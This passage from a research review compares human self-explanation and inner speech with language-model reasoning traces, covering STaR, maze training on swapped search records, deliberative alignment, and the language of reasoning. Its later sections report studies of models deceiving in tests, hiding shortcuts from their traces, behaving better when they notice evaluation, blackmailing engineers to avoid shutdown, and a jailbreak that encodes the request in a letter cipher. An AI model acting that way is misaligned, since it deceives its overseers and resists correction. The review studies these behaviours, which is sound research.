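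Internal measurements give these phrases some support. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reconsidered more often in traces where a probe had detected uncertainty, though the timing was inconsistent. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) examines choices instead of transcripts, fitting one mathematical model to those of people and language models, with settings for factors such as memory and strategy. It finds that longer reasoning makes the models' strategies more like people's, but says it is unclear how the traces relate to the computation behind the answers.

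Kargupta and colleagues propose testing one kind of step at a time, for example by changing the result of a check and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 8 by 4 and writes that the result matches the target of 32. Researchers could replace this with a statement that the result is too low. If the model then looks for another solution, its checks can redirect its work. If it keeps the answer, the researchers would have to see whether it first corrected the false statement, as in other tests with inserted errors.

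## Explaining to oneself, and training models on their own rationales

A worked solution to a physics problem may treat a knot in some string as "the body" without giving a reason. A student who works out the reason may do better on the next problem. Developers likewise train language models on reasoning the models wrote themselves, to improve the models' performance on later problems. In both cases, the words could help through their content or through some other effect of producing them.

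### Students who explain examples to themselves

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked eight students to say what they understood after each line of three textbook physics examples. None of the students had taken college physics, and all had first studied the background chapters until they could answer questions on them. In one example, a block hangs from strings that meet at a knot. Three forces act on the knot, and they must add up to zero because it isn't moving, but the textbook leaves the student to work out most of this.

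The students often said nothing, but some explained much more than others. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that the four students who later solved more problems averaged 82% correct and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had produced 2.8. The better students may also have been more able or more interested in physics, and either could have led them both to explain more and to solve more problems.

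The 1994 study tested whether the act of explaining helps. Fourteen eighth graders explained each of 101 sentences about the circulatory system as they read, and ten others read the passage twice instead. After reading that the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place, one student said that the septum is like a wall and keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which the sentences hadn't stated.

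Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among the others. On the hardest questions, such as why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery less efficient, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

Some of the difference may have other causes. The students who explained spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the passage, while the others spent 1 hour and 6 minutes. The experimenters also stopped the explaining group at 22 places to ask what a part of the system was for, and some of the test questions depended on that. But students in the second group could have explained the text to themselves silently, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

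### How much explaining helps

Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined studies of this kind in 2018. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, gives their average effect as g = 0.55, so students prompted to explain scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who weren't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student would do better than about 71% of the unprompted students.

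The effect varied with the kind of explanation. In Clearing House Unterricht's table, it was 0.87 for prompts to develop a concept, 0.42 for prompts to justify something, and 0.19 for prompts about the student's own thinking, though only three comparisons tested the last kind. The effect was 0.79 when students studied a text and 0.36 when they studied worked examples, the task on which Chi's team first noticed it. These figures come from different experiments, so other differences between them may explain some of the variation.

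*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains from self-explanation on tests given right after the lesson, but much less evidence that the gains last or that the method works in ordinary classrooms.

Most early studies compared explaining with not explaining, so the students who explained also ended up with more information. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that students might learn just as much if someone gave them the same explanations. In its preliminary results, ready-made explanations worked less well than the students' own, which suggests that producing an explanation helps students beyond the information it contains.

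### Why explaining helps, and when it misleads

The simplest account is that explaining fills gaps. The passage on the circulatory system gave the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts, and students had to infer the rest. According to the British Psychological Society, Bisra's team thinks explaining also shows learners what they don't know and helps them correct what they thought they knew. For example, many people wrongly believe that blood can pass through the septum, and a student who says that the septum keeps the blood from mixing has replaced that belief with a better one. In the 1994 study, all the students who explained a lot reached a correct model of the circulation, while many of the others didn't.

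Explaining may also lead people to look for general patterns. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reviewed experiments in which people who explained while learning new categories were more likely to discover a broad pattern in the examples. Looking for a pattern can mislead people when it has exceptions. A student who explains that veins carry blood low in oxygen because the body has already used the oxygen might then get the pulmonary veins wrong, since these carry oxygen-rich blood from the lungs. People who explain also take longer to learn categories with exceptions, as the research on tasks that get harder with verbal thinking found too. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) describes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some parts of learning and made others worse.

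None of these accounts requires students to use words. Chi and colleagues accept that other ways of constructing an answer, such as drawing a diagram, might also help. On that view, the benefit comes from making inferences, and explaining in words is a convenient way to get students to make them.

### Learning by thinking

People can learn by explaining something to themselves, which is odd because they receive no new information. Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking, a term that also covers mental simulation, analogy and reasoning. She proposes that learners can have information in a form they can't yet use. Someone who knows that today is Wednesday, and that a certain parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays, may still drive there until they put the two facts together. Similarly, it is easier to tell whether a number is even after converting it from Roman numerals.

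She applies the idea to language models as well. When a user asked GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700, it first answered no, then wrote out the multiplication, got 420 and corrected itself. Her other example is a model that trains on its own rationales. GPT-4's correction helps only while it remains in the model's input, because writing it doesn't change the network the way training does. A student who works out why the septum matters may remember it the following week, but a model needs further training to keep what it worked out.

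### The STaR loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made that further training part of the method. They started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples with rationales, and a large set of questions that had answers but no rationales. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options are mouth, grocery cart, supermarket, fruit basket and fruit market. The first attempt below is invented, but the second follows an example in the paper.

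1. The model writes a rationale and an answer. It might reason that people buy grapes at a fruit market and choose that.
2. A program compares the answer with the key, finds that it is wrong and discards the attempt.
3. The program asks again, this time marking "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, so a cart makes the most sense.
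4. The answer now matches the key, so the program keeps the rationale but removes the mark from the question.
5. After the model has tried all the questions, the researchers train the original GPT-J on the rationales they kept. They then repeat the whole process with the newly trained model.

The retry lets the model learn from questions it can't yet answer. But the resulting training examples hide the fact that the model knew the answer when it wrote the rationale, because the saved text presents the rationale as if it had come first. The model isn't given the answer when it later faces new questions, so these examples don't necessarily teach it to leave causes out of its rationales.

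| Model | Correct on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-J trained on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J trained with STaR, no retries | 68.8% |
| GPT-J trained with STaR, with retries | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone | 73.0% |

STaR also raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, from 5.8% with training on answers alone to 10.7%, though retries added little there.

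The program never checks whether a rationale makes sense. With five options, a model that guesses will be right about a fifth of the time, and the program will keep the rationales for those correct guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose rationales only restated the question. They warn that the problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, where half of guesses are right.

### From STaR to reinforcement learning

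Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a standard reinforcement-learning method. In effect, it gives each attempt a weight of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempts with weight 1 more likely. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sums up the central idea as sampling rationales and then verifying them.

Later methods also learn from failures. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which uses both right and wrong attempts to train a second model that judges solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero uses wrong attempts more directly. Suppose 4 of its 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so DeepSeek's formula gives each right attempt a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The negative weight makes the wrong attempts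 less likely, whereas STaR ignores them. Unlike STaR, R1-Zero also never retries a problem with the answer given. In both methods, the reward doesn't depend on what the trace contains.

### Training on the wrong maze

If only the answer earns the reward, the steps might not need to be right. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Before each path, the training text contained a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of:

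f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the neighboring cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3. The record lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the search or finishes with it.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. These records had the right format but were useless as directions. The table shows the share of new mazes for which each model found a working path.

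| Training mazes | Text before the path | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped record | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct record | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped record | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped records worked at least as well as the correct ones here, and much better for the models trained on randomly placed walls. Further training by reinforcement learning, with the same method as R1, raised the score of the model trained on swapped records to 99.5% on mazes without loops, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct records. Neither model trained on swapped records ever wrote a valid search before a correct path.

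Reinforcement learning also sometimes made valid reasoning less common. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed close to 98%. These figures probably overstate how bad the records became, because a single wrong line makes the whole record invalid.

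### What the swapped records might do

The result seems to contradict Zelikman and colleagues, who found that training on bad or irrelevant reasoning kept a model from generalizing. When they sampled rationales more randomly, the model's arithmetic steps became nonsensical and it stopped improving. A further maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. Accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the records, then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Rationales sampled at random mix good and bad reasoning, which may be worse for a model than text that is always irrelevant.

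This still doesn't explain how irrelevant text helps. It may work like filler dots, by letting the network do more computation before it answers. Or the model may learn general facts about mazes from the records, such as which cells are next to each other, even when the records describe the wrong maze. Deleting the record at test time would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still found the path, the records would have helped only during training.

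The experiments were also small and narrow, using models with about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and one kind of puzzle, a maze. The answer is a path, which is itself a series of steps, so a model can do some of its work while writing the answer. A reasoning model that writes in English starts with a great deal of knowledge, and its developers can't check its steps this way. But Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the mazes.

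Other studies have found similar results. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on wrong steps and right answers answered questions better than models trained on right steps. It also cites a study in which a model improved at mathematics and coding after training on traces full of wrong calculations. Gandhi and colleagues similarly found that examples with wrong answers prepared Llama for reinforcement learning about as well as correct ones. But a trace with a wrong sum can still show how to divide up a problem, so these results are less surprising than the maze results.

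### The objection to calling it thinking

Kambhampati's group, which also ran the maze experiments, argues that researchers shouldn't call this text "reasoning" or "thinking". In their view, it is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and it doesn't have to make sense to people. They say that any meaning in the traces may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it, though they don't claim that traces never mean anything.

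Their best practical argument is that a model's reasoning trace can lead people to trust a wrong answer. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the model's trace or a summary of it. Another study suggests that the text that helps a model can be quite different from the text that helps a reader. R1's long traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

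Some of the group's other arguments are weaker. Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss R1's "aha" by arguing that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change. But probes of R1 have found sudden changes in which answer its internal activity favors, even if these don't reliably coincide with such remarks. Kambhampati's group also says that no theory connects the meaning of the steps to the answer. A theorem by He and colleagues does connect a trace's content to the answer on tasks too long for one forward pass, though that content needn't be readable, so the warning to users still stands.

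The group also doubts that a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. For the model trained without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes with randomly placed walls. On 100 grids with no maze to solve, the model found only five correct paths and often wrote until it reached its length limit. Trace length tracks difficulty better in larger models on at least some tasks, since Claude Sonnet's traces grew steadily with the number of room swaps it had to follow.

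### Understanding and right answers

Teachers value a student's explanation for the understanding it produces. Chi's team counted a remark as an explanation if it went beyond the text, then asked students questions that the text didn't answer. STaR keeps a rationale if the answer that follows it matches the answer key. A student can benefit even from a wrong explanation because, as Lombrozo notes, trying to explain can expose a conflict between two beliefs. Such conflicts can't explain why the swapped records helped, since those records had nothing to do with the maze the model was solving.

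One could test a model's understanding as Chi's team tested the students', with problems unlike those it trained on. After STaR training, GPT-J solved many sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any it had seen, which suggests it had learned something general about carrying. But in the maze experiments, the models trained on irrelevant records also did better on an unfamiliar kind of maze. Success on new problems is therefore weaker evidence that the written reasons were the ones that mattered when the learner is a model rather than a student.

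## Talking oneself into self-control and reasoning over written rules

People also talk to themselves to control what they do. Someone about to send an angry email may silently say "wait until morning" and then wait. Similarly, a reasoning model may write that a policy forbids a request and then refuse it. The words match the behavior in both cases, but they may not have caused it. The person may be cautious by habit, and the model may have learned to refuse such requests whether or not it cites a policy.

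### Luria's bulb experiments

In the 1950s Alexander Luria studied how words come to control action. He gave young children a rubber bulb connected to a recorder and told them to squeeze it whenever a light came on. The youngest squeezed at the light but often kept squeezing after it went off. Luria concluded that words can start a child's action at an earlier age than they can stop it.

At about three, children did better if they said "Go!" at each light. Luria then told children to squeeze for one color and not for another, saying "squeeze" or "don't squeeze" each time. Many of the younger ones squeezed while saying "don't squeeze". Children could squeeze twice while saying "Go! Go!", but those who said "I'll squeeze twice" tended to give one long squeeze. Luria inferred that at this age speaking triggers a squeeze whatever the words mean, and that the meaning starts to control the response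 at about five.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Jarvis in 1968, and Miller, Shelton and Flavell in 1970, had children do similar tasks with and without speaking and didn't find the changes with age that Luria described. A 1982 replication by Tinsley and Waters was more favorable to Luria. The results may vary partly because speaking on cue is a second task for a three-year-old. The safest conclusion is that telling small children to talk doesn't reliably give them control over their hand movements.

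Luria also studied adults with brain damage. *How Does Task Presentation Impact Motor Inhibition Performance in Young Children?* describes a patient of his with damage to the left frontal lobe, who had to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once. The patient learned to do this after long practice, but went back to copying the examiner when the opposite rule was added, to tap once after two taps. Luria reported that such patients could often repeat an instruction correctly while failing to follow it.

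Healthy three-year-olds do something similar. In 1996 Philip Zelazo and colleagues had children sort cards by one feature, such as color, and then asked them to sort by shape. Many three-year-olds could say where each shape should go but still sorted by color, so being able to state a rule is not enough to make someone follow it. According to *Beyond the Senses*, children don't manage such switches until they are about four.

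### Teaching impulsive children to instruct themselves

Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman tried to teach children self-control by teaching them what to say to themselves. In their 1971 study, an adult first did a task, such as copying a pattern of lines, while talking aloud. The adult asked what the task was, planned to go slowly, made a mistake on purpose, corrected it calmly and finished with some praise. The child then did the task while the adult gave the instructions, and repeated it while saying the instructions aloud, then whispering them, and finally saying them silently. Over a few lessons, this sequence follows the path that Vygotsky proposed for private speech.

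Fifteen second graders from a remedial class took part. Some had four half-hour sessions in which an adult taught them to instruct themselves, some spent the same time with the adult without this training, and the rest only took the tests. The trained children improved more on a maze test, a picture-matching test and parts of an intelligence test, and the improvement lasted at least a month. But they behaved no better in class, and their teachers didn't rate them as more self-controlled.

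In a second experiment, with 15 impulsive younger children, watching an adult use self-instruction made the children slow down, but only those who also practiced it themselves made fewer mistakes. This is better evidence that the words themselves help, because both groups had seen the same example. Still, the children who practiced also had more chances to do the task carefully, which may explain some of their improvement.

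The lack of change in the classroom remained a problem. In 1985 Howard Abikoff and Rachel Gittelman reported that 16 weeks of cognitive training, which included self-instruction, gave hyperactive boys no benefit beyond that of their medication. Self-instruction is still used in broader programs. *Slow cortical potential neurofeedback and self-management training in outpatient care for children* describes a German program for ages 6 to 12 that begins with exercises in looking, describing and listening carefully, then introduces a stop signal. The program's developers, Lauth and Schlottke, cite 11 studies in its support. But because the program has so many parts, a good result wouldn't show that the self-talk was responsible.

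Younger children may transfer a strategy more easily if the new task is similar to the old one. *Judgments of relevance in preschoolers* trained four-year-olds to cue themselves about the goal of a task. The trained children maintained their performance when the materials changed, but so did children who had only repeated the task, and the trained children's advantage was only a trend.

### Restraint without the inner voice

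Suppression studies interfere with people's inner speech, whereas training studies add to it. In *The voice of self-control*, Tullett and Inzlicht (2010) gave participants a go/no-go task, in which people press a button for one signal and hold back for another, alongside either a verbal or a spatial second task. Participants pressed more often with the verbal task than with the spatial one. The effect was larger in a version of the test that involved switching, and other experimenters have found that people cue themselves in words when they switch.

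The study measured people's general readiness to press a button. For example, someone might press for 95 of 100 "go" signals and wrongly press for 20 of 100 "no-go" signals. If blocking inner speech changes these figures to 98 and 30, the person can still tell the signals apart about as well as before but has become more inclined to press. Tullett and Inzlicht conclude that the inner voice helps people restrain their impulses, which is reasonable if the spatial task was as demanding as the verbal one. But the words may only have kept the rule in memory, while some other process produced the restraint. The task also required people to hold back a button press for only a fraction of a second, which is very different from keeping to a diet.

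### Plans that work later

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a kind of self-instruction that people prepare in advance. A person who wants to read more might decide, "If I sit down on the bus, then I'll open my book." In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such if-then plans and found that the plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations.

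Later analyses found that the benefit depends on the goal. Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues reviewed studies of eating in 2011 and found an effect size of 0.51 for adding healthy foods and 0.29 for cutting out unhealthy ones. In 2024 Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague combined 642 tests and reported average effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues asked employees to write down a date and time for a flu shot, the share who got one rose from about 33% to 37%.

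In Gollwitzer's explanation, the plan links a cue to an action, so that the cue later triggers the action with little thought. If he is right, the person doesn't have to say anything on the bus, because putting the plan into words earlier already created the link. This resembles amortized computation, with one sentence in place of long practice. It also complicates the question of whether words cause compliance or accompany a disposition, because words can create a disposition that later operates without them.

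### How developers train models to cite rules

Developers had long used written rules to train language models, but mostly without showing the rules to the model. In the usual methods, people or other models judge which answers follow the rules, and the trained model has to infer the rules from those judgments. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different method for the company's first reasoning models. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes it, the training goes as follows:

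1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It gives the model requests together with the safety rules that apply to them. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts it keeps.
4. OpenAI trains the model on these examples. Because the rules are gone from the prompt but still appear in the trace, the model learns to recall them.
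5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests without the rules in view. The scoring model still has them and supplies part of the reward.

In OpenAI's sample trace, a user encodes a request with a simple letter substitution and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it in the trace and finds a question about how to take payments for a pornographic website that the police can't track. It then goes over the policy on helping people break the law, writes that the code was probably meant to get around that policy, and refuses.

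The trace clearly helps here, since the model has to decode the message before it can judge the request. It is less clear whether the lines about policy help. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and other models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound harmful. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, including reasoning at length about everything, so we can't tell from the comparison what citing the rules contributed.

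Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the method to pass safety reasoning from one model to another, training six small models on traces written by seven reasoning models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often with reasoning included, which suggests that a model can cite rules without following them. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, more than half the answers were safe for many of the requests that had first led to an unsafe one.

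Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to what each small model had learned before the safety training. The trained model's internal activity was more like the original model's during unsafe answers than during safe ones. Choosing the answer least similar to the original model out of eight cut the success rate of attacks by about 28 to 35% on average, depending on the test. The similarity therefore helps identify unsafe answers, but it is weaker evidence about their cause, because the training mostly taught the models to refuse, and any answer that isn't a refusal might look more like the original model.

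### Fewer covert actions, and more awareness of tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, applied the method to the harder problem of preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they taught two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of principles. One forbids covert actions and strategic deception, another requires the model to report violations, and a third tells it to treat doubtful actions as violations.

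They then measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Separate researchers had built the tests, which covered more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In conversations typical of real use, the rate of deception, such as falsely reporting that code had been fixed, fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two rates differently and warns against comparing them directly, but it says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

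One possible reason is that the trained models more often recognized that they were being tested. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning traces, covert actions became more common, and adding such remarks made them rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they noticed a test. Ordinary reinforcement learning to improve ability also made models notice tests more often, so the problem isn't specific to this kind of training.

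The edits to a few sentences in the trace changed the model's behavior without changing its training, so those sentences weren't just accompanying a decision the model had already made. But they were about tests, not rules. OpenAI reports that the trained models quote the principles in their traces, and says that relying on these principles helps the models in new situations. The before-and-after figures can't confirm this, because the training changed both what the models write and how they are disposed to act.

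OpenAI also points out that training against scheming could teach a model to hide it better, which would look just like success from outside. The researchers read the traces to try to tell the two apart, but this works only if training hasn't taught the model to keep its motives out of them. Google's accidental penalty taught a model to keep its shortcuts out of its traces in this way.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

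A model that has learned only which requests to refuse may have no guidance in a situation its training didn't cover. Anthropic encountered this problem in tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In 2026 several groups tried to make good behavior carry over to new situations by teaching models the reasons for it.

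In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's general training and its training in how to behave. In this stage, the model learns from invented documents that discuss its specification, the developer's written account of how it should act. The researchers report that this substantially reduced misbehavior of the kind Anthropic had found.

In an example from *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models were trained on the same chats, which expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Before that, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Each model then extended the cheese preferences in line with the explanation in its documents. Since the chats were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

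The method doesn't always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports tests with different documents, some showing misaligned AI and others aligned AI. The misaligned ones made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, which set the model had read made little difference. These documents may have worked less well because, unlike the cheese documents, they didn't explain the behavior that later training taught. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed Li and colleagues more closely, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that later training on chats was effective at making the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations.

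OpenAI's specification has also moved toward reasons. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the document and is testing new ways to teach the values.

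Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the change is smaller than it looks. He still reads the document as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. That is a serious weakness if the aim is judgment, since a model could get an easy example right without having learned the reason for it. According to one passage he quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. This bears on the problem with tests, because noticing a test would matter less if models learned to do this, though it is hard to test whether they have.

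### Whether the rule on the page makes the difference

Changing the rules after training is one way to separate the effect of written rules from that of a trained disposition. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) did this without further training. A model answers with a set of principles in its prompt, then rates its answer against them, criticizes it and revises it. The models followed the principles significantly better this way, even when the principles were quite different from those their developers had emphasized. Training can't have given a model a specific habit of following principles it was never trained on, so the written principles must have had an effect.

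Training can still improve how a model uses such text. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models to reason about whatever principles they were given and tested them on new principles. In paired comparisons, their answers won 82.5–94.7% of the time against models that simply had the principles in the prompt, and 66.8–86.9% of the time against models that were also prompted to reflect on them. The second comparison matters more here because both sets of models reasoned about the same rules in writing. The trained models must have learned something about applying rules that a prompt to reflect doesn't supply.

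Neither study fully isolates the effect of the trace, because the principles were also in the prompt and could have affected the answer directly. Deliberative alignment allows a cleaner test because the rules are no longer in the prompt. Researchers could delete the sentences that cite a rule, or replace the rule with its opposite, and let the model continue, as OpenAI and Apollo did with remarks about tests. If a model refused just as often after its trace had stated that the policy allows the request, without correcting that statement, the refusals would come from a trained habit and not from the citation. If it complied, the citation would be affecting the answer.

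Asking the model to leave the rules out of its reasoning trace would be simpler but less reliable. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that models follow instructions about their reasoning text far less well than instructions about their answers.

Developers can also train what a model says about its principles separately from what it does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) had models state rules for their own behavior and rewarded them when the rules and the behavior agreed. Agreement had been incomplete before training and improved afterward, including on requests and principles the models hadn't seen in training. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the rules or the behavior changed, because a model can also reach it by stating a rule that describes what it already does.

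Psychologists could run a similar test on self-instruction. They could train children as Meichenbaum and Goodman did, then give them the picture-matching test twice, once while repeating a word and once while tapping. If the children went back to guessing quickly only while repeating the word, they would still be relying on what they had learned to say. If they stayed careful both times, the training would have created a habit that no longer needed the words, as an if-then plan is supposed to do.

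## Which language reasoning is put into

Someone who speaks Polish and English can silently say "wait until morning" in either language, and a model trained on Chinese and English text can write its reasoning in either. If the choice of language changes the result, the words must affect the thinking rather than only accompany it, even if they only bring different memories to mind.

### The language people use for inner speech

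Most of the evidence comes from surveys. The linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele surveyed 1,579 multilinguals online, who had 77 first languages between them. They generally preferred their first language for inner speech, but 56.6% said they used their second for it frequently or all the time, and 37.9% said the same about mental calculation. In *From obscure echo to language of the heart* (2015), he found that 1,454 adults reported using later languages less for emotional inner speech than for inner speech in general. They talked to themselves in a later language more if they used it often, felt proficient in it and had a social life in it. Those who began learning it between the ages of three and seven also did so more than those who began later.

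In *Self-reported use and perception of the L1 and L2*, Dewaele studied 386 people who said they had complete command of two languages and used both constantly. They still preferred their first language for inner speech, calculation and anger. When experimenters told English-speaking learners to do a grammar task using only French or Spanish, the learners still silently used English to recall the rules and plan what to say.

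Moving to another country can change the language of a person's inner speech. Among 167 multilinguals with German or Asian first languages, those who lived in English-speaking countries reported more English inner speech than those who had stayed in their home countries. Hammer (2019), in *Bilingual cogito*, studied 149 Polish-English bilinguals in the UK, and those who felt most at home in British culture used the most English in their heads. The change can also reverse. One German speaker thought entirely in English after ten years in the UK, but began thinking in German again while raising her daughter to speak both languages.

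These surveys share the weaknesses of other questionnaires about inner speech. They also miss an experience that, according to the linguist Aneta Pavlenko, many migrants describe in their memoirs. They recall a period when their first language was fading, they didn't yet know the second well enough, and they struggled to put their thoughts into either. This suggests that they had thoughts before they had words for them, but they were recalling the experience years later.

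### Arithmetic in two languages

In 2001 Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught Russian-English bilinguals new arithmetic problems and facts, some in Russian and some in English, and then tested them in both languages. People retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language in which they had learned them, but they retrieved approximate numbers and facts without numbers equally well in both.

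Exact sums therefore seem to be stored partly as words, like a memorized line of verse, while a sense of rough size isn't. This may be why people who have switched to a new language for most purposes often still count in the old one. The evidence is consistent with words helping people recall answers they learned earlier, but it doesn't show that people calculate in sentences.

### Decisions in a foreign language

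In 2012 Boaz Keysar and colleagues reported that people make different choices when they read a problem in a foreign language. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes the well-known task they used. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. People tend to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but are more willing to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. This difference shrank or disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language.

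Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found a similar effect on moral choices. They asked 725 Spanish and English speakers whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that was about to kill five others. 18% said yes in their native language and 44% in a foreign language. When they could save the five by pulling a switch that sent the train toward one man, the figures were 81% and 80%.

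The second result helps to rule out confusion as the explanation. If people hadn't understood the questions and had answered at random, both figures would have moved toward 50%, so the 81% would have fallen as the 18% rose. The effect also appeared both when Spanish speakers read English and when English speakers read Spanish, so neither language was responsible by itself.

Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens the horror of pushing someone. But *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found that a foreign language weakened emotion in both dilemmas while changing choices only in the footbridge dilemma, and that the weaker emotion didn't account for the change. Geipel and colleagues propose that people recall social and moral rules less readily in a foreign language because they learned most of those rules in their native one.

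Later work suggests that the effect is smaller than it first appeared. In *Decision-making depends on language*, Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 91 experiments, which had 13,886 participants in total. Using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the less emotional choice by 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). If 20% of people would push the man when using their native language, about 25% would do so when using a foreign one. Results varied so much between experiments that, with the same 20% in the native language, the foreign-language figure in a new experiment could be expected to fall anywhere from about 7% to 60%.

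The analyses also differ on who is affected. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers were less likely to sacrifice the one man. Del Maschio and colleagues found no effect of proficiency. Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, also found none, but they did find that the similarity of the two languages mattered. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when a problem involves emotion and a detailed story, and is mostly absent from numerical and logical problems. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, in *Using a foreign language does not make you think more*, likewise found no effect on tests of reflection and numeracy.

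This pattern fits the idea that words bring feelings and rules to mind less effectively in a foreign language. It counts against the idea that people reason more carefully in one. Researchers varied only the language of the problem and didn't record which language people used silently while deciding, so the effect may come from reading rather than inner speech.

### A reward for keeping to one language

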